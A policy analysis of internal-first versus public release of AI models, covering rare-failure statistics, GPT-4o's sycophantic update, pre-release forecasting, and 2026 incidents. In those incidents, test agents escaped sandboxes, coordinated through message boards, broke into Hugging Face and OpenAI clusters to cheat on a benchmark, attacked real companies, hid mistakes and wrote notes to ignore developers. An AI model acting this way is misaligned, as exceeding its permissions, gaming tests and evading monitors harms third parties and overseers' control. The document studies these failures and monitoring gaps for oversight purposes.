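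Anthropic does publish bad news. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found the document reassuring overall, but only assuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

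The public may learn least about models that stay inside a company. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, but Axios reports that the company has no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos. Faults that staff find in such a model may become public only through a periodic risk report. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that regular risk reports may be one of the few ways to ensure that anyone identifies and manages the risks of internal use.

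These cases also lack a control group. Staff use came before certain discoveries, but it is unclear how many of the same faults a developer would have found with better tests, or with one week of staff use instead of six. Anthropic lists the main incidents with Mythos Preview without dating them, so a legislator cannot tell whether most of the learning happened in the first few days or near the end.

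The closest comparison is a small pilot in which outside partners also used Mythos Preview. They reported no serious alignment incidents, while staff use produced a few dozen. The partners may have used the model too little to encounter rare faults, or Anthropic may have been less able to see what happened on their systems. Under either explanation, the amount of use and the quality of monitoring would matter more than the number of days.

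## Which failures does internal use miss, however long it lasts?

Internal use misses some failures because they are too rare to turn up in the amount of work one company's staff can give a model. A longer internal period helps somewhat with these, but it does almost nothing to reveal failures triggered by things that only outside users do.

### How much a clean record proves

If a failure occurs independently with probability p in each interaction, the chance of seeing no failures in n interactions is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n interactions without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n.

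If a company's 5,000 staff each have 100 interactions a day with a new model, they will have 15 million interactions in 30 days. Even if they never see a particular failure, its rate could be as high as 2 in 10 million. The public would encounter it often at that rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts language model use at billions of queries a day, and each billion would produce 200 failures.

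This assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the true failure rate could be ten times the limit inferred from a clean record. The table shows how many failures the public could still face each day, at a billion interactions a day, after staff have used the system for different periods without noticing one.

| Days of staff use | Interactions | If staff notice every failure | If staff notice one in ten |
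|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 million | 200 | 2,000 |
| 90 | 45 million | 67 | 670 |
| 365 | 183 million | 16 | 160 |

Even if this company noticed every failure, it would need 3 billion failure-free interactions, or more than 16 years of use, to get the figure down to one failure a day.

Internal use probably provides weaker evidence than the table suggests, because staff interactions are not independent. A thousand engineers asking about the same code provide less evidence than a thousand strangers asking about different things. The bound is only an upper limit, though, and the true rate may be zero. How much this matters depends on the failure. Two hundred clumsy replies a day among a billion would hardly matter, but one usable set of instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster.

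### People who do not work there

The 3/n bound covers only the kind of use that produced the n interactions. A model's public failure rate is an average across groups of users, weighted by how much each group uses it, and internal use gives no weight to groups that are absent from the staff. For example, *SCARCE* (2026), a proposed method for estimating rare failures, models the public as a large, mostly benign population with a small hostile fraction, and the failure rate depends on the size of that fraction.

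Suppose that one public interaction in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, an effort to get a model past its safety training, and that one attempt in 100 works. Then one interaction in a million is a successful jailbreak, which amounts to 1,000 a day if the model handles a billion interactions a day. Staff who never attack the model could use it indefinitely without seeing one.

Internal use can miss failures that depend on how a request is worded, even when the user means no harm. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Staff at an AI company tend to write like professionals, and mostly in a few languages. If a system responds safely to their English, that is weak evidence that it will respond safely to a teenager's slang, and even weaker evidence for a language none of them speak.

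Internal use also misses failures involving people in crisis, even though such people are not rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Australian Psychological Society reported as some 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 15 million interactions would include about 1,500, but the 15 million staff interactions in the example would almost certainly include fewer, because most people would not confide in a work tool that their employer monitors. Internal use also misses failures involving children, since none of the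 staff are children.

Some harms also build up slowly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. They wanted to know whether its humanlike voice mode made people too attached, and found that it made no difference. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, logs of staff use could not have revealed the pattern, because engineers use a model for hours a day as part of their job and nobody asks them afterwards whether they are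 lonelier.

### Software that staff do not run

Customers also use a model through software that may differ from what the developer's staff use. In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, and neither internal use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems at first.

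The most instructive of the three was a bug that Anthropic released on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after an hour away, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it had acted and repeated itself. The bug got through human and automated review, several layers of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A separate experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

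Another change was an instruction for the model to keep its replies short. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no decline and shipped it on 16 April. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

These were faults of quality, and nobody suggests they endangered anyone. But they happened at a company whose staff use the product heavily, and it was customers' reports that finally allowed engineers to identify them. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. An internal-first law could require the same with little difficulty, but it could not give staff every system that customers use the product with, such as a hospital's records system or a bank's twenty-year-old database.

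### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a behavioural fault that a developer's staff did not stop before release is harder for either side of the argument to use, because some of the staff had noticed the fault. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

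According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, such as better use of memory and fresher data. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

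OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which they gave candidates to a small share of real users and compared their reactions with other users'. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that its users were also more likely to come back the next day.

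Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

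OpenAI launched the model with good scores and happy test users, although a few colleagues were uneasy about it. Users began to complain almost immediately, and one got the model to say that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

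That earlier version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but OpenAI kept the March version as the default because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was fully live for only a few days, so most of any harm ChatGPT caused must have involved other versions.

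Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It added sycophancy tests and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try a model early and comment on it. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

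A longer internal period might have stopped HH if the uneasy staff had used the time to build a proper test. But they had raised the problem before launch, and managers overruled them. A legal minimum number of days would still have left the decision to those managers. A lack of outside users was not to blame either, since the A/B test put the model in front of members of the public, and they liked it. OpenAI needed to know whether conversations were good for people, but it measured whether people enjoyed them.

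Public use quickly added a very large number of blunt opinions. It had also produced an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Internal use is unlikely to produce such emails.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer can learn more from limited use than the 3/n bound suggests if it looks at probabilities as well as outcomes. A model can answer the same question safely 9,999 times and harmfully the next time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but complied at least once with 74% of the requests when it answered each 10,000 times.

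In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turn this into a forecasting method. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model will misbehave, even if it hasn't yet. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the highest p in a much larger sample of queries.

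They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their broader tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast can still help a developer prepare for failures that a clean record of internal use would not reveal.

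Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe one. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers. The method depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If it seldom produces failures that the original would, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate can collapse (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

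Neither method makes up for the absence of outside users. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble the ones the model will get after release, and they did not study what happens when that is false. Applied to staff logs, their method would forecast what a staff a hundred times larger would see. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate prompts by a fixed mathematical procedure and estimate how often models run on too long or repeat themselves, using as few as 200 trials and no access to the model's weights. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models fairly, but they do not estimate how often real users will see these faults.

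### Replaying the public's conversations

The obvious remedy is to test a new model on real requests from the public. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company now does this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools and producing forbidden sexual content. The main study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

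Unlike the replays of staff work described earlier, this replay deliberately excluded employees. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed substantially, the replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7. The new model also seemed not to recognize the replays as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replays as tests, about the same share as for real traffic, compared with nearly 100% of conventional evaluations.

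Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They beat that assumption only where behaviour changed. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in public use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers can reduce. When they went back to GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared, they found that a replay would have exposed it before release.

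OpenAI doesn't expect the replay method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur about 5,000 times a day. On numbers alone, a month of staff use in the earlier example could detect rarer failures, even if staff notice only one in ten. But the replay better represents the people who will use the system. It still omits anyone who refused to let OpenAI use their data or chose a temporary chat, and they may include some of the users with the most sensitive problems.

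Also, the conversations exist only because an earlier model was already public. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will ask it for things that don't appear in the old logs, and Williams and colleagues caution against reading their results as evidence about such jumps in capability.

Outsiders can do a rougher version of this. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to be useful to a regulator or university without access to private logs.

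### The case for gradual public use

If some failures appear only in public use, a developer might do better to release early and learn from them. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, which would justify great caution with each model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next, and society needs time to adapt to each. Some supporters of a public-first rule extend the argument to research use.

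There is some evidence for this. After a summer of alarming reports, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that undesirable replies fell by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. Developers would have struggled to learn from their own staff what those conversations look like, but the users in them had not volunteered to help developers learn.

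Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects that this reasoning subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Learning from mistakes also requires that the mistakes be reversible. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day, but it could not take back advice that a user had already followed.

Leaked information can spread before a developer removes it, as a harmless incident in 2026 showed. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox and posted a new technique to a public contest in training small language models quickly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries credit it, including one from a rival company's model. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had described a method for attacking power stations.

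OpenAI concedes much of this. It expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only tools that the AI has developed. By July 2026, it was also using the phrase "iterative deployment" for limited internal use. The argument for widening access gradually therefore doesn't settle who should get access first. It is persuasive for faults like flattery and forgetfulness, which are common, visible and mostly reversible, but it is a bad argument for rare catastrophes, because the first failure observed could be a catastrophe.

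### Who could fill the gaps before release

Outside red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are the natural substitute for criminals and jailbreakers. They can find a failure in a week that ordinary use by staff would not reveal in years. But as Eshra and colleagues point out, searching for prompts that break a model shows where and how it fails, not how likely such a prompt is in normal use. A red team also works under a contract and a deadline, and it will have fewer members than the number of people who attack the model once it is public.

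Developers can close the other gaps mostly by hiring. They can pay native speakers to test in their own languages, and OpenAI already has independent clinicians grade replies to users in distress. Recruiting people as testers during a psychotic episode would be unethical, so developers have to rely on expert judgement and replayed conversations instead. Even effects that develop slowly sometimes show early signs. When outside red teamers tried ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024, they thanked it more often than usual, and at the end some told it, "I'll miss you." This was one of the signs that led to the month-long study.

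Partners bring their own software and kinds of work, so they are the best check on the sort of problem Anthropic missed in Claude Code. But because they are vetted organisations, their use exposes no problems involving children and few involving crime.

Staff can't reproduce the public's mix of users, but a developer can start with a small share of the public. If a finished product would handle a billion interactions a day, giving the new model to 1% of users produces 10 million a day. Within a day and a half, that is more than staff produce in a month. If the developer picks the users at random, they will be roughly representative, unlike volunteers for an alpha test, because enthusiasts sign up first. The GPT-4o test included public users, but the developer didn't ask the right questions. A small trial can also run for months, with surveys, while everyone else keeps the old model.

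Developers see less of what external users do than of what their own staff do. When users of Claude reported worse answers in 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. Staff use lacks variety but is easy to inspect, which is a reason to want both internal and external use.

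An internal-first rule would require internal use to come before outside testing. Red teams, native speakers, partners and a 1% trial all involve outsiders, and an exemption for evaluators would not cover most of them. A law meant to fill these gaps early would have to exempt nearly every form of limited outside access, so it would in effect only ban wide release until staff had used the system.

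## What can go wrong while a model is only inside the company?

A model can be more dangerous inside the company that built it than after release. Staff may run it with fewer safeguards, it may have access to code, computing clusters and credentials that no customer's version can reach, and few outsiders know it exists. This concern was largely theoretical until 2026. That summer, several companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

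### Why checks at release come too late

METR argued in 2025 that a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company has access. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or its agents could pursue unintended ends by sabotaging research or copying themselves off the company's machines. METR contrasted this with ordinary products such as cars, which are crash-tested before they go on sale because the main danger is to the people who will use them. It compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take precautions long before they have anything to sell. METR still considered tests before release necessary because they can prevent harm by outside users.

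METR also objected to the secrecy. If a company announces a model only on the day of its release, the public has already borne the risks of internal use without knowing about or agreeing to them.

Some safeguards on a public model are separate from the model itself. They include classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within the task, and sometimes a second model that reviews risky actions. Developers switch off some of these when they test how well a model can hack, because otherwise they would partly be measuring the safeguards. This is a sound reason, but it means the model runs with the fewest safeguards on the tasks where it is most likely to attack something.

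Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, believe the problem is wider. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan told a briefing on 29 September 2026 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards had not been deployed. Chan called this a potential factor in some recent incidents, without naming one, and doubted that the evaluations companies publish reflect how they use their models. The warning drew heavily on incidents that the companies had already disclosed, so it adds little independent evidence. It also applies more to testing and training than to everyday staff use, since OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents by the summer.

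### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution.

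Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, and a research model of similar size, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

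| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | None |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service | An internal team sees some of this activity around then, but the runs continue |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run that is using the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
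| 4–7 July | Agent activity knocks out the service | Staff take it offline, rebuild it and resume the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and connect them to Hugging Face |

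The agents were trying to cheat on their test by searching Hugging Face, which they guessed might host the answers. Once they could run commands on one of its servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test.

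The cheating did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer the grader would accept, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it, which OpenAI's version did not.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside review by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. The review counted about 1,200 agents in the unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The count therefore leaves out May and June, and the agents that took over part of OpenAI's network on 19 July.

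Some agents refused to take part in the hacking because they judged it unethical. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, though no person had given permission. A developer that tests one agent at a time could easily miss how agents influence each other in this way.

### Who noticed, and who could act

Hugging Face's own security systems, which use AI to sort through alerts, detected the intrusion. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company did not know which model the system used, and it had informed law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

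OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its own network. Investigators found credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its involvement a day later. The model's secrecy made the attack harder to trace, because Hugging Face could not have suspected a model it did not know existed.

Safety filters, which the attacking agents had run without, also hampered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

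OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. They first reached the internet through the shared service 55 days before the tests were shut down. Staff saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to these early signs. More time inside the company would not have fixed this, because the people who saw the evidence either did not pass it on or did not think it serious enough to stop the work.

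OpenAI's systems for monitoring a model's written reasoning did not cover these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the behaviour in a retrospective test was easier than detecting it for the first time. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

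In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The same model can therefore be far more dangerous in a test than when customers use it.

The agents' access inside OpenAI was also worrying. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model used keys that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. They then reached login tokens for services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage access to its cloud systems. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

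### Shutting the model down

Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It reported all work on the research model's family shut down by 23 July, but found another checkpoint still running and stopped it on 29 July. It had also locked down the weights. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks.

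OpenAI then restricted network access across its research systems and began requiring stronger isolation for code written by models. It extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to tests and reinforcement learning where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It has also begun training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

These measures address the failures OpenAI found, but problems continued. On 26 September, OpenAI announced a second pause, this time in training its most capable models. Two days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

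### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could get online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company whose test environment Anthropic was using. The models were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though they had been through safety training.

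The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose website shared the name of its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's infrastructure. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
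- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were carrying out their assigned task on a false assumption. That explanation fits the third case best. It is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

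Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the attack. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months but found the incident only in late July, within a day of starting to look. It notified the organisations within three days of finding these cases.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, later documented 19 more actions of this kind by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the case involving Mythos 5, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests of them, and paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios'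 *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed on 18 September, only after a newspaper had asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. An error by one outside tester can therefore affect several developers.

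### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included sandbox escapes, attempts to get past monitors and hijacked websites. The figure came from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow.

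The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave, so they were not all break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The total also depends on how much testing the companies do. Anthropic designed one set of tests so that a model could complete the tasks only by escaping its sandbox, and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The total is little help in estimating how likely a serious incident is without the number of runs and a breakdown by severity.

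In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents besides the Hugging Face one (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working notes, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. In another, models in training tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. The earliest of the six dated from the previous October, almost a year before it became public.

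Outsiders also learned late about some incidents that affected them. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, but the public didn't find out until 24 September, when the prime minister announced it and complained that OpenAI had been too slow to reveal it. The government said no personal information had been accessed.

OpenAI now aims to report straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. But complex cases involving third parties, which outsiders most need to know about quickly, will generally take longer. The deadlines are voluntary, and the industry has no common standard for disclosure.

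Security experts disagree about how much these incidents reveal about AI rather than careless engineering. Those quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blame preventable weaknesses in the test environments, and note that the models were trying to complete their assigned tests. This explains Anthropic's three cases well, because the route to the internet was already open. It explains less of OpenAI's, because the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. OpenAI's alignment research lead, Kai Chen, blamed weak security controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. Better sandboxes would probably prevent many of these incidents, but a developer cannot count on building one without flaws.

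### What these tests imply for a waiting period

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test rather than helping staff with everyday work, so the incident is poor evidence about how often ordinary internal use leads to a break-in. The few dozen significant incidents during staff use of Mythos Preview are better evidence, and none that Anthropic described was as severe.

An internal-first rule would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Releasing a model also does not end the danger inside the company. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, and over the following days agents running it with reduced safeguards still took part in the attack. What a model is allowed to access and who monitors it matter more here than whether customers already have it.

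An internal-first rule would need an exemption for outside evaluators, which the Irregular cases also complicate. Early access can put a model with reduced safeguards on another company's systems, so the exemption should require evaluators to check that the model cannot accidentally reach the internet and to monitor it during the test.

A testing-first rule has a different problem, because it would permit safety testing, the activity that went wrong. Even annawang's strict version allows it. In the Heron example, a 90-day wait would extend testing before research use from ten days to 90. Dangerous runs wouldn't necessarily increase ninefold, since the developer could use the time to read the logs and repair its sandboxes. But if the law required only that 90 days pass, a developer could spend all of them running hacking tests in a badly sealed environment.

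The case for testing first still holds. If a model will attack its surroundings when it gets stuck, it is better to learn this before hundreds of researchers give it access to their code. But the test environment has to be at least as secure as the systems the test is meant to protect. Developers can switch off filters that would distort the results and still monitor the model's reasoning and actions, since monitoring need not change what the test measures. They also need someone with the authority to stop a run while an alert is unexplained.

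Even a well-designed testing period could start too late. OpenAI's agents left their first messages for one another in May, while the research model was still in training, and the training then rewarded some of the cheating. The required period under an internal-first or testing-first rule would not normally have started by then.

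## Does internal use speed up AI research out of public view?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving roughly twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the change. METR spent eleven weeks with the company in 2026 and could publish only part of what it saw. Much of the work behind the speed-up involves models that nobody outside the company can use yet. An internal-first rule that didn't limit what staff do with a model would extend the time when only they can use it.

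### How one model brings the next one sooner

Suppose a researcher on the Heron team thinks of a better way to train Heron's successor. Someone has to write the code, train one small model with the change and one without it, check that any difference isn't due to chance, and decide whether to use the idea in the next big training run. Heron can write the code in minutes, start both runs, restart them if they crash overnight, and have the results ready by morning. Training the small models still takes as long as before, but the researcher can now test ideas that weren't previously worth two days of programming. The good ideas reach the successor sooner, and the successor can then do more of the same work on the model after it.

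Handing research to models in this way is called AI R&D automation. If each generation of models helps build a more capable successor, the loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports something similar at Anthropic, where a researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI had let them test many more ideas. This kind of speedup can matter even if models can't do research alone. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

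### More time alone with the model

An internal-first rule would not start this loop, but in the earlier example it gave Heron 100 days instead of 50 to work on its successor before any outsider had access to Heron.

How much a delay between internal and external release matters depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains 1.5 points a month on a capability index. Outsiders who get each model 60 days after the developer's researchers are then 3 points behind. If AI doubles the pace of research, the same delay leaves them 6 points behind.

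| Time the developer has the model to itself | Gap at 1.5 points a month | Gap at 3 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days (Heron, no rule) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 60 days | 3 | 6 |
| 100 days (Heron, internal-first rule) | 5 | 10 |

If a legislature set the delay at 90 days, the gap would therefore still grow as research sped up. The legislature could prevent much of this growth by letting staff use the model for ordinary work, but not for AI research, during the compulsory period. Without that limit, a developer could meet its legal duty by using Heron full-time to develop its successor. It might also have more computing power to do so, since no customers would be using Heron.

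### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR described its access as unprecedented. Its staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

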